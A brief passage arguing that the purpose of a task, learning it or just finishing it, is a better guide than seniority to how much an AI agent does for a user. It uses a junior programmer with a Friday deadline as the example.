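The purpose of the work is a more reliable guide to design than seniority. A school or employer usually knows whether someone is meant to learn from a task or only finish it, without having to infer anything about the person, and the answer doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. The choice is harder when someone needs to do both, such as a junior programmer who has to deliver a feature on Friday and maintain it for the next three years. An agent that wrote the whole feature would meet the deadline, but one that asked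 the programmer to explain each step might miss it. Someone at the company has to decide whether the deadline or the learning matters more before anyone can choose the right design.
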